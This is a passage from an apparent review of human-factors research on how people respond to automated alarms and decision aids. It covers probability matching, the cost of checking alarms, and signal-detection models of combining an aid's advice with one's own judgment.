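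Participants seem to have treated the stated figure as an average and adjusted it for each panel. If they had simply matched it, these rates should have stayed near 50% or 60%. Adjusting could be reasonable, because one real fault can set off several alarms, but the adjustment was very large. By Bayes' theorem, moving from 50% to 97% makes sense only if the busy panel is about 32 times as likely when the test alarm is true as when it is false.

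The position and timing of the other alarms also mattered. Alarms next to the test alarm raised confidence by about 10% more than the same number of alarms up to three positions away. Alarms that came on at the same moment produced over 20% more "true" responses than alarms up to 32 seconds apart. Participants responded less when they "knew" that the other alarms had nothing to do with the test alarm, but this did not eliminate the earlier effects. The remaining influence is harder to justify, because an unrelated alarm is no evidence that the test alarm is true.

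The claim that people match a known number therefore applies only when they have nothing else that looks like evidence. Even then, an average near the stated figure is weak support for the claim, because someone who responded 23% of the time on quiet panels and 97% of the time on busy ones could average 60% without using the figure on any trial. Operators of real control panels often see several alarms at once, so I expect simple matching to be less common there than in a laboratory with one alarm at a time.

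### Which figure to state

Designers can use several accurate figures to tell operators how reliable an aid is. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three of them at the University of Michigan. It used the drone task that Schuler and Yang later adopted, so participants could look up the photographs, though doing so made their steering worse. A detector sounded "Danger" or stayed silent. Each of the 60 people in the analysis completed 50 trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time.

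One group learned each detector's overall reliability, a second learned its two predictive values, and a third learned its hit rate and its correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials on which it stays silent). Participants had to work through an example calculation until they got it right, and the figures stayed on the screen throughout.

The hit rate is the chance of an alert when there is a threat, but an operator who has heard an alert needs to know the chance that there is a threat. To work that out from the hit rate, she has to take the base rate into account, as in the earlier calculations. The worse detector caught 87% of threats, but only 54% of its alerts were true, because threats appeared on only 30% of trials. Participants couldn't have worked out the 54% at the start, even if they had known how, because nobody told them the base rate.

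The choice of figure clearly affected what people did when the detector was silent. The table shows how often they accepted the silence without looking at the photographs.

| Figure that seems to apply to a silent detector | Worse detector: figure | Worse detector: silences accepted | Better detector: figure | Better detector: silences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-rejection rate | 69% | 38% | 89% | 60% |
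| Overall reliability | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 84% | 97% | 91% |

For each detector, people accepted more silences when the figure they were given was higher. They may have read that figure as the chance that a silence was correct, although only the negative predictive value means that. This can't fully explain the results, because the better detector's correct-rejection rate and overall reliability were almost equal, yet acceptance was 60% in the group given one figure and 80% in the group given the other. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the groups were small.

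Du and colleagues conclude that telling people an aid's predictive values and overall reliability led to more appropriate use. Part of their argument is doubtful, because they take the predictive value as the optimal rate of acceptance. On that view, a person should accept 97% of the aid's silences when 97% are right. That is probability matching, and if every check takes the same effort, the best policy is to accept all the silences or check them all.

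The scores support the conclusion without relying on that standard. Out of a possible 15 points per trial, people who knew the predictive values averaged 10.97 with the worse detector and 12.22 with the better one. The averages were 10.58 and 12.15 for those who knew the overall reliability, and 9.93 and 11.38 for those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates. All three groups scored about equally at finding threats. The group that knew the hit and correct-rejection rates lost points on steering, presumably because its members kept leaving that task to check for threats when the detector was silent, even though its silence was nearly always correct.

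The figures made no reliable difference to how people treated alerts. In every group, the share of alerts that people followed without checking was lower than the share that were correct (the positive predictive value), which the researchers regard as too much checking. But 11 of the worse detector's 24 alerts were false, and each one a participant caught was worth five points, so checking that detector's alerts may well have been worthwhile.

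### Learning from feedback

Participants in the Michigan experiment also got feedback after each trial, so they could correct a figure they had misunderstood. When nobody states a figure, people can learn an aid's reliability only from feedback. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. The students could see the ships' details on the screen and gave their own answer before seeing the advice. After learning the right answer, they estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be correct.

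The adviser's reliability sometimes changed without warning, for example from 90% to 75% after 40 ships. On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and hadn't fully caught up by the end. The adviser's latest result also had a large influence on them. Many learning models produce this pattern with a delta rule, which moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

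new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of 80% to 72%. With α = 0.3, one error lowers it to 56%, and a second in a row lowers it to 39%. The model that fitted best overall runs a slow learner and a fast one in parallel, and switches to the fast one when the outcomes become surprising enough. But the best-fitting model varied considerably from person to person.

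People who always choose the answer that seems better could still sometimes disagree with an opaque aid if their estimates of its reliability are unstable. A technician with α = 0.3 would start to overrule her device after two errors in a row, because she would believe that it was usually wrong. Her agreement rate would fall below 100% even though she wasn't matching. Telling her the device's reliability should prevent this if she believes the figure. This is consistent with the light experiments described earlier, in which people who knew the odds chose the likelier bulb more often than those who had to learn them.

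Matching may make an aid's reliability harder to learn. According to Spain, Wiegmann found in 2002 that participants who matched could not accurately estimate the aid's reliability, and he attributed this to the effort of tracking both their own results and the aid's. These participants had no raw data. Someone who always agrees with the aid needs to track only one score, because she is right exactly when the aid is. A matcher has to remember that whenever she overruled the aid and was wrong, the aid was right. If she loses track, she may mistake her own 68% accuracy for the aid's. Underestimating the aid's reliability could also lead people to overrule it.

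Schuler and Yang show how people can come to use an aid as they learn from feedback. Their 41 participants received no figure for the aid's reliability but could check the photographs. The table divides their 100 trials into quarters. The first two percentage columns give the average share of "danger" and "safe" answers that people followed without checking the photographs. The last two columns count the people who followed more than 90% or fewer than 10% of those answers without checking.

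| Trials | "Danger" followed unchecked | "Safe" followed unchecked | People at an extreme on "danger" | People at an extreme on "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 29% | 44% | 23 | 17 |
| 26–50 | 42% | 57% | 24 | 16 |
| 51–75 | 53% | 63% | 29 | 20 |
| 76–100 | 54% | 65% | 31 | 26 |

By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 people were each following either nearly all "danger" answers or almost none. Their compliance rates had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, close to the 50 that would result if everyone had followed either all of the answers or none. The group seemed to be learning to match only in the averages, which drifted towards the shares of answers that were correct, 70% for "danger" and 84% for "safe".

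The growth came from people who had started to follow the aid nearly every time. Their number rose from 4 to about 16 for "danger" answers and from 8 to 20 for "safe" answers, while the number at the low extreme hardly changed. Each quarter had only seven or eight "danger" answers, so a few people could have followed them all by chance.

People at the low extreme may have been using the aid, because someone who looked at the photographs after every alarm would also have followed no alarms unchecked. Still, the experiment is good evidence that practice can move people towards a consistent policy when nobody has told them how good the aid is.

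### Alarms and answers with their own likelihood

A likelihood alarm has two or more levels, each with its own chance of being true. In the experiment by Bustamante and Bliss, yellow alarms were true 5% of the time and red alarms 88% of the time. Students could check the alarms by opening the engine readings.

The response rates reported earlier, 80% for true alarms and 27% for false ones, can be used to work out how often the students checked alarms of each colour. Students couldn't tell true alarms from false ones of the same colour until they opened the readings, so they should have opened both equally often. Of the 16 red alarms, 14 were true, as were 4 of the 84 yellow ones. Together, these figures imply that the students checked about 96% of red alarms and 25% of yellow ones. Matching would have given 88% and 5%. On average, then, the students came close to the best policy for red alarms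 but checked about five times as many yellow ones as they would have by matching.

Under the two-stage scoring, and if students always read the engine data correctly, they would have earned about 92 points per session with the graded alarms and 44 with the plain ones. The best possible policies would have earned 110 and 54. Students fell short of the best by 18 points with the graded alarms and 10 with the plain ones, so the gain seems to have come from better alarms and not from students using them more skilfully.

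Likelihood displays don't always help. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues in which people looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. People could see the returns, and rings around each one showed how likely it was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

An aid's stated confidence can also confuse people when it is below 50%. Spain's 2009 dissertation used the same radar task as Spain and Bliss and may include some of the same students. The aid always indicated that a target could be present, with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and targets again appeared at those rates. Participants, who had glimpsed each image, reported a target on 36%, 54% and 75% of trials respectively.

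Many participants said they relied on the aid only at 75%, because they thought it was wrong at the lower levels. But a 25% chance of a target is a 75% chance of no target, which is just as useful. Spain suggests that the screen should have shown it that way, citing Yates and colleagues (1998), who recommended showing confidence only between 50% and 100% for a choice between two options.

Two of Spain's decisions make the averages hard to interpret, although they look like matching. He removed nine of the 115 participants, the most extreme responders, because they had always given the same answer. He also defined optimal compliance as reporting a target on 25%, 50% and 75% of trials. Each right answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, so a person who could see nothing in the image would have done best by always reporting a target at 75% and never at 25%. By Spain's measure,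 that person would have complied too much at 75% and too little at 25%.

Showing an aid's confidence in each case can work better than giving a single overall figure. Spain describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots flew 28 simulated trials with a system that monitored ice. Some saw its confidence change between 89%, 50% and 25%, and others used a system with a fixed accuracy of 70%. The first group made better decisions and stalled less often, while the second tended to follow the system too much. The pilots were also flying the aircraft, so they may have noticed the effects of ice for themselves.

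### Recent experiments with AI systems

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which people received an AI system's answer with a stated accuracy and had no way to judge the answer themselves. The closest is in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). The 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had judged more common and how confident it was. They decided whether the AI was right, earned a cent if they were correct, and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the animation couldn't help participants decide, but they didn't know that.

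Nobody told participants how accurate the AI was. It was right on half of the 50 trials, so always agreeing with it was no better than guessing, and the confidence score was the only useful clue. For three groups, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right, although the scores were too high in one group and too low in another. Participants' accuracy in these groups rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten. For the fourth group, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Participants' accuracy in that group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials.

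Li and Steyvers model how a person turns the AI's stated confidence c into her own belief v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she reacts to its confidence. A version of the delta rule updates both after each trial. The model's average estimates before any learning are 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A person with those values would read 50% confidence as a 65% chance of being right, and 20% confidence as about 41%. People therefore seem to have started out trusting the AI more than its low scores warranted, and feedback corrected this for most of them.

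The experiment shows that people can learn what a confidence score means when they have no other information. It doesn't show whether they match or maximize, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so sharply. A participant who had learned the scores perfectly could have been right about 97% of the time by maximizing and about 96% of the time by matching her answers to the probability at each score.

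*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compared people who received figures on an AI's reliability with people who didn't, but both groups could see the raw data. The 377 participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their estimates. Only half were told how the AI was trained, how accurate it was overall, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21.

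Both groups revised their estimates in the same way. They revised them most when the AI contradicted a view they already held strongly, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong view. On average, an estimate shifted only seven percentage points towards the recommendation. Perhaps the figures had little effect because two of them were equivalent to hit and correct-rejection rates and participants, as in the Michigan experiment, didn't know the base rate.

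In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate overall, but participants had already judged each image themselves. The researchers also warned them that the AI might miss images that people find easy, which gave them a reason to overrule it on some trials but not others.

The card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) is closer to an opaque aid in that players could not check the drawn card. They guessed whether a card drawn from a pile of 65 was red, and could revise the guess after seeing an AI's confidence that it was. The confidence was perfectly calibrated, meaning it equalled the average chance of a red card across all the piles with that score, though not the chance for each pile. But each player had also seen 21 cards from the pile, while the AI's confidence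 was only about as informative as seeing 13. If the players saw no cards and the AI always gave the same confidence, the game would be the valve task with a stated accuracy.

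## What changes when an alarm can be checked

An operator who can look up the readings behind an alarm can check it instead of simply acting on it or ignoring it. Without the readings, she knows only what share of such alarms are true and has to base her decision on that. Checking lets her judge the individual alarm, but it takes time and attention.

Gérard and Manzey reported in 2010 that access to raw data can reduce the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 people, all using the container task. Each experiment had five groups, for whom 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Participants won or lost two points on each container and earned 1.5 points for each correct chemical order.

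| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| What they could do | No check | Check in about 8 seconds | Check in about 14 seconds | Check, with a third task to do |
| Usual response when 10% of alarms were true | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| When 30% were true | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| When 50% were true | Act on about half | Check | Check | Check |
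| When 70% were true | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| When 90% were true | Act | Act | Act | Act |

### Individual strategies without a check

In the first experiment, described earlier, average response rates looked much like matching in the three groups for which half or fewer of the alarms were true. But most of the 35 people in those groups used one of two strategies. Sixteen ignored at least 90% of the alarms, which the researchers call negative extreme responding. Another 16 used a mixed strategy, acting on some alarms and ignoring others. The remaining three acted on nearly every alarm.

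The next table breaks these numbers down by group, using the group sizes and the researchers' statistical tests. The last column assumes that people at the extremes acted on either none or all of the alarms.

| Share of alarms that were true | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Acted on nearly all | Average response rate of those who mixed | Implied group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 15% |
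| 30% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% | 30% |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% | 47% |

The people who mixed their responses acted on more alarms than matching predicts. The group averages are still close to the share of true alarms because the people who ignored nearly every alarm pulled them down. In the 30% group, the mixers' average did not differ significantly from exact matching, but with only five people the test could easily have missed a real difference. In the 10% group, the classification exaggerates how far the mixers exceeded matching, because anyone who acted on 10% of the alarms or fewer counted as ignoring them.

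When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, 16 of 21 people acted on nearly all of them, and the other five acted on some and ignored others. When 10% or 30% were true, the best policy was to ignore every alarm, and 12 of 23 people came close to doing so. Altogether, 35 of the 56 participants acted on nearly all alarms or almost none, compared with about 10% of participants in the experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton.

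People were much more consistent about green lights. In the three groups where at least 86% of the green lights were correct, everyone accepted nearly all of them. In the group with the best alarms, only 41% of the green lights were correct. Participants in that group would have scored more by reworking every container the system approved, but only two of the ten did so in the second block.

### An eight-second check

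In the second experiment, participants could click a "check" button and select the container from a list. Two seconds later, a coloured image of the heat in the container appeared, and they could always tell from it whether the product was good. Checking took about eight seconds in total, during which they could not work on the chemical orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people for whom 10% or 30% of the alarms were true, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block, and nobody ignored 90%. Most people checked nearly every alarm, even when nine in ten were false. Decisions about alarms were right 98% of the time in the 10% group and 95% of the time in the 30% group.

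People with better alarms did worse, at 82% correct in the 70% group and 87% in the 90% group. Someone in the 90% group who acted on every alarm without checking would have been right 90% of the time. Checking always led to the right answer, so the 87% implies that people let some alarms pass without responding, perhaps because they were busy.

Checking alarms left participants less time for the orders. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, participants averaged 60.5 correct orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the corresponding groups of the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, because people spent effort on alarms they could have ignored at little risk. Whether that term is fair depends on how much a check was worth.

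### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a one-minute bench test tells the valve technician for certain whether a valve is faulty, and each wrong label wastes ten minutes of the factory's work. If the device is right on 80 valves in 100, always agreeing with it leads to 20 errors and 200 lost minutes, while matching leads to 32 errors and 320 lost minutes. Testing every valve is better than either, because it takes 100 minutes and leaves no errors. If the device were right on 95 valves in 100, always agreeing would lose only 50 minutes, so she should not test the valves.

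The earlier cost rule, with p for the share of true alarms, C for the net cost of a needless response and L for the net loss from ignoring a true alarm, extends to this case. Let K be the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. A check is worthwhile if K is smaller than both (1 − p)C, the expected cost of acting, and pL, the expected cost of ignoring the alarm, which means

K / L < p < 1 − K / C

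Below this range the operator should ignore alarms, and above it she should act on them without checking. If K is too large, the range disappears and she should never check. A check is less useful if it is imperfect, and it has no value if the result could not change her decision.

In the container task, C and L were both four points. A check therefore gained 0.4 points per alarm when 10% or 90% of the alarms were true, 1.2 points when 30% or 70% were true, and two points when half were true.

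The number of points lost per check is harder to establish. The 14 orders that participants gave up per block were worth about 21 points. The alarm system gave about 47 alarms per block in those groups, so participants lost about 0.45 points per check if they checked every alarm and nothing else. They also checked some green lights, which would lower the figure. But someone who sent 75 orders in a 13-minute block, as in the first experiment, would have earned about 1.15 points from orders in eight seconds. The first estimate is probably closer, since participants could check when they had nothing else to do.

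On either estimate, participants were right to check when 30%, 50% or 70% of the alarms were true. When 10% were true, checking roughly broke even on the lower estimate and lost about three-quarters of a point per alarm on the higher one. So only the 10% group might have checked too much, and even they may not have lost many points by doing so.

### Longer checks and heavier workload

In the third experiment, participants had to inspect the pressure as well as the temperature, which increased the time per check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less than in the second experiment, but the pattern across the five groups hardly changed. Only three of the 60 people ignored more than 80% of the alarms. Six of the 12 people in the 90% group and two of the 12 in the 70% group acted on nearly every alarm without checking.

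People may still take into account how long it takes to get information. Participants sent about 59 correct orders on average, the same as in the first block of the second experiment, so the longer check may have interfered with their work less than its length suggests. They also cut back more on checking green lights than on checking alarms.

The fourth experiment instead added a third task, which was to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. The extra task changed behaviour much more than the longer check had. People in the 10% group now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. In the 70% group, acting without checking became the most common response. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% of the alarms were true.

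The formula predicts a change of this kind because time spent on a check could displace nearly twice as much paid work. Participants earned about 163 points per block from the two other tasks, compared with about 88 from the orders alone in the first block of the second experiment. If each check lost a participant one point, checking would be worthwhile only when between 25% and 75% of the alarms were true. People in the 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% groups mostly acted in line with that rule, so the return of the cry-wolf effect under heavy workload may have been a sensible use of limited time.

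In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alarms had no benefit over ordinary alarms when the cost of checking was increased. A benefit might have been expected, because graded alarms show the operator which alarms are most uncertain.

### Why people check alarms that are probably false

If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as acting on a false one, then ignoring an alarm that is true 10% of the time is as risky as acting on one that is true 90% of the time. But participants in the second experiment mostly acted on the 90% alarms without checking them, and checked nearly all of the 10% alarms. Even under the heavy workload of the fourth experiment, people checked more when 30% of the alarms were true than when 70% were.

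Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have regarded a miss as worse than a false alarm regardless of the points, especially since they were playing chemical plant operators. Or they may have found it more excusable to be wrong after following an alarm than after ignoring one. The researchers compare the second explanation to "action bias", a term from research on goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

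Green lights help to separate these explanations, because ignoring a true alarm and accepting a false green light both lead to a miss, but only ignoring the alarm contradicts the system. When people could check, they seem to have feared misses. In the second experiment, they checked about 40% of the green lights when 93% of those lights were correct, even though such a check gained only 0.28 points, less than checking an alarm that was true 90% of the time. But when nobody could check, eight of the ten people whose green lights were usually wrong did not consistently overrule them, which looks more like reluctance to contradict the system. Laziness may also explain some of this, because letting a container pass took no effort.

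An experiment that deducted points for checking gives some support to the fear of misses. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search a blurred image for the digit 3. The students saw the image for one second with a cue from an automated system, and could give up two points to see it again for three seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an error by more than ten percentage points.

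The researchers described the task to half of the students as cancer screening with an alarm system, and to the others as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions, but students in the cancer version looked again more often. Most of that difference came from students whose system was prone to false alarms.

In both versions, students rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when 80% of each were correct. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are especially unwilling to risk missing something. Or a second look may have been more useful after a "no target" cue, because someone who spots a 3 knows it is there, but someone who doesn't find one among nine blurred digits in one second may have overlooked it.

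Whichever explanation is right, a reluctance to dismiss alarms could account for how people behave with and without checks. An operator who doesn't want to ignore an alarm will check it if she can. If she can't, she may act on more alarms than she should, as the people who mixed their responses in the first experiment did.

### Does missing raw data cause matching?

In the first experiment, where people couldn't check alarms, 12 of the 23 people in the 10% and 30% groups ignored nearly every alarm and nine mixed their responses. Almost everyone investigated alarms in the second experiment, where checking was possible. The second experiment also used different participants and raised the maximum bonus from €8 to €15, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a big change.

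Being able to check an alarm gives people a third option, which is usually better than acting on the alarm or ignoring it. If they then stop matching their response rate to the proportion of alarms that are true, this doesn't show that they matched because they lacked the raw data. Nor does it show that they have learned to bet well, since they can now look up the answer instead of betting. To show that, an experimenter would have to look at the alarms they chose not to check and see whether they treated all of those the same way.

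The 90% group in the second experiment suggests that people can respond inconsistently to alarms even when they have access to the data. In the second block, five of its 16 members acted on nearly every alarm without checking. The other 11 acted directly on between 23% and 82% of the alarms and checked most of the rest, although nothing distinguished one red light from another. Checking had replaced inaction as their alternative to acting directly. If every check was equally inconvenient, they would have done better to choose one response for all alarms. But some checks may have been more inconvenient than others, since interrupting a half-finished sum is worse than checking between orders.

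Lacking the data to check alarms is also not enough to make people act on some and ignore others. In the first experiment, most participants who heard mostly true alarms acted on all of them. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey found the same in *Do we really need more stages?*, a later Human Factors paper. They used a similar container task in which nobody could check the alarms, and assigned 60 students to four alarm systems that were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones. One system gave an alarm on fairly weak evidence, and 43% of its alarms were true. Another required stronger evidence, and 69% were true.

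Most people with the first system acted on some alarms and ignored others. Everyone with the second acted on nearly all the alarms and accepted nearly all the green lights. They also missed fewer faulty containers than people with any other system, even though the second system itself missed more than the others. Making the alarms correct more often ended the pattern of acting on some and ignoring others, without giving anyone raw data.

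The remaining two systems had graded warnings. One had three levels of alert, which were true 18%, 50% and 88% of the time. Ten of its 14 users ignored nearly all of the weakest warnings, and about half acted on nearly all of the middle ones, so many people treated the levels as a choice between acting and not acting. But the paper classes every response rate between 10% and 90% as probability matching, so it is better evidence about who responded consistently than about who matched their response rate to how often the warnings were true.

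A direct test would keep the task the same and vary only what people learn from a check. One group could open a display that shows whether the alarm is correct, another could open a display that contains no information, and a third would have no display. If people in the second group knew their display was useless and still became more consistent, then having something to look at would itself matter. If only the first group improved, then raw data would help because of the answers it provides, and people given only a proportion would still treat it as they did before.

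## How people combine an aid's answer with their own judgment

An operator who sees the raw data on every trial has both the aid's answer and her own judgment. She no longer has to take time from another task to look at the data, but she has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

Bartlett and McCarley carried the idea of matching over to this situation in 2017. In their model, the operator takes the aid's answer on some trials and uses her own judgment on the rest, and the evidence has no influence on which trials are which. This is random deferral. The share of trials on which she defers equals the aid's reliability, R, so with a 93% aid she defers on 93% of trials. Her hit rate is then a weighted average of the aid's and her own:

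joint hit rate = R × aid's hit rate + (1 − R) × operator's hit rate

The same formula gives the joint false-alarm rate, with false-alarm rates in place of hit rates. Deferring to the aid makes no difference when the person and the aid agree. The model therefore treats every disagreement as a random choice, with a 93% chance of using the aid's answer.

Bartlett and McCarley call this probability matching, but deferring at random doesn't make a person's agreement rate equal the aid's reliability. Suppose the valve technician has a pressure trace for each valve but cannot read it, so her own judgment is a guess. Her device is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 valves, she defers on a random 80 and guesses on the other 20, and about ten of her guesses match the device's answer. She agrees with the device on about 90 valves. She is right on 64 of the 80 and about ten of the 20, or about 74 in total.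 A technician who matched her agreement rate to the device's reliability would agree on 80 valves and be right on 68.

Someone who aims for a set rate of agreement has to contradict the device on purpose, while someone who defers at random contradicts it only when she uses her own judgment and it differs from the device's answer. If the technician learned to read the traces, she would agree with the device on more than 90 valves, since both would usually be right. An operator who defers on a given share of trials will agree with the aid on at least that share, apart from chance variation.

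### Measuring sensitivity

An operator's share of correct answers depends on how well she can tell orange images from blue ones and on how readily she answers "orange". Bartlett and McCarley separate the two using signal detection theory, which assumes that each image leaves an impression on a line from very blue to very orange. Orange images tend to leave impressions closer to the orange end, but the impressions from the two kinds of image overlap. The operator sets a threshold on this line and answers "orange" whenever the impression falls on the orange side of it.

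Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average impressions left by the two kinds of image, measured in standard deviations. It can be worked out from her answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A hit here means answering "orange" to an orange image, and a false alarm means answering "orange" to a blue one. A d′ of zero means the operator performs at chance. If the two colours are equally common and she favours neither, she is right on 69% of trials with a d′ of 1, 84% with a d′ of 2, and 93% with a d′ of 3.

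A second measure gives the position of her threshold:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It is zero if she has no leaning, negative if she answers "orange" readily, and positive if she is reluctant to.

### Other ways to combine two opinions

The simplest alternative to random deferral is the coin-flip model, which Bahrami and colleagues (2010) proposed for pairs of people. When the operator and the aid disagree, each one's answer is equally likely to be the final answer. This is the same as deferring on half of all trials.

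In another model, the operator ignores the aid if she is more sensitive than it is, and always follows it otherwise. She needs to know which of them is more sensitive, but nothing about individual trials.

Both of these policies discard information, because an operator who is nearly certain of a colour treats the aid in the same way as one who is guessing. In the shifting-threshold model, from Robinson and Sorkin (1985), her certainty does matter. After the aid answers "orange", she requires less evidence of her own before she agrees, and after it answers "blue", she requires more. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a more recent experiment, gives the best position for the threshold. If p is the chance that the image is orange, given the aid's answer, then

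best threshold = log[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where d′ is the operator's own sensitivity. An aid that is right 93% of the time offers odds of about 14 to 1. She should therefore overrule it only when her impression favours the other colour by more than 14 to 1.

An operator can do better still if the aid reports how strong its evidence is. In the optimal-weighting model, she averages the aid's evidence with her own, giving each a weight in proportion to its sensitivity. If the two sources make independent errors, the result is

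best joint d′ = √(operator's d′² + aid's d′²)

The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's paper omits the squares from this formula and has a minus sign instead of the plus in the formula for c. The paper's results agree with the versions given here.

The table applies each model to an operator with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, which are close to the values in the dot task. It includes two more models that Bartlett and McCarley tested. In one, the operator answers "orange" if either her own judgment or the aid's is "orange", and in the other, she gives her own evidence and the aid's equal weight. The last column shows how much each model's prediction exceeded the d′ that participants achieved, averaged over all three experiments.

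| Model | Joint d′ | Correct answers | Prediction minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 2.42 | 88.7% | −0.27 |
| Random deferral on 93% of trials | 2.90 | 92.7% | 0.11 |
| Better judge decides | 3.00 | 93.3% | 0.29 |
| "Orange" if either thinks so | 3.09 | 88.7% | 0.46 |
| Best shifting threshold | 3.27 | 94.9% | 0.69 |
| Equal weights | 3.54 | 96.1% | 0.92 |
| Optimal weights | 3.61 | 96.4% | 1.00 |

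A higher d′ doesn't always mean more correct answers. An operator who answers "orange" whenever either opinion favours it is right no more often than one who flips coins, because she calls so many blue images orange. The d′ formula counts those false alarms as a bias toward "orange" rather than a lack of sensitivity.

The table also shows that the exact weights matter little. An operator who weighted the aid's evidence and her own equally would lose only about 0.3 percentage points compared with the best weights, even though the aid is much more sensitive than she is.

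### Three experiments with a 93% aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people. Participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral by colour. After 50 practice trials without the aid and 50 with it, they completed 100 trials of each kind and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Participants were told in the instructions that the aid was 93% accurate and that they were free to disagree with it.

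In the first experiment, the aid gave a colour and a number, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only the colour. In the third, it gave both again, and participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each wrong one.

The aid helped in all three experiments, raising the average d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58. If the two colours were equally common, the reported hit and false-alarm rates imply that participants were right on about 84% of trials alone and 90% with the aid. But the aid alone was right on 93%, so the average participant would have done better by copying its answer every time.

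The random deferral model came closest to the observed sensitivity (d′) in all three experiments. With the data pooled, it overestimated d′ by 0.11 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.22). The coin-flip model underestimated participants' performance, and the other five models overestimated it.

The participants' individual answers don't fit random deferral, even though the result above looks like good evidence for it. Someone who defers to a 93%-accurate aid in nearly every disagreement should answer "orange" almost every time the aid does, whatever the dots look like, so her measured threshold, c, should differ greatly between trials on which the aid answers "orange" and trials on which it answers "blue". Bartlett and McCarley's figures imply a difference of about 4.0 for random deferral, 2.7 for the best shifting threshold and 1.7 for the coin flip. The actual difference was about 1.3, so participants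 leaned towards the aid's answer only about a third as much as random deferral predicts.

### How two strategies can produce the same score

The sensitivity result doesn't show which strategy people used, because very different patterns of overruling the aid can produce nearly the same number of errors. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted a shifting-threshold model to the data, participants' thresholds moved by an average of about 0.57 standard deviations after each answer from the aid, about half the best shift. The next table shows, in rounded numbers, what this would mean over 1,000 trials for an operator who is right on 84% of trials without the aid.

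| Strategy | Times she overrules the aid | Aid's errors she corrects | Right answers she replaces with wrong ones | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Random deferral on 93% of trials | 14 | 4 | 10 | 73 |
| Shifting the threshold by 0.57 | 99 | 45 | 54 | 77 |
| Shifting the threshold by the best amount | 35 | 25 | 10 | 51 |
| Coin flip | 102 | 28 | 74 | 113 |

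Random deferral and the small shift lead to 73 and 77 errors, a difference that would be hard to detect in 100 trials, but the second operator overrules the aid about seven times as often. She catches two-thirds of its mistakes but also changes 54 of its right answers to wrong ones, so she does no better overall. An experimenter who looked only at d′ could not tell her from someone who rarely overrules the aid.

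An operator with a d′ of 2 who shifts her threshold only 0.57 from neutral overrules the aid when her own impression favours the other colour by about 3 to 1. She should overrule it only when the odds reach 14 to 1. Odds of 3 to 1 would be about right for an aid that was correct 76% of the time. So participants acted as if the aid were much less accurate than they had been told, or as if their own impressions were much clearer than they were.

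The table describes a single typical person. The real participants made closer to 100 errors per 1,000 trials, perhaps because they varied in skill and in where they placed their thresholds. A few people who are very bad at the task can add many errors.

### Which strategy did participants use?

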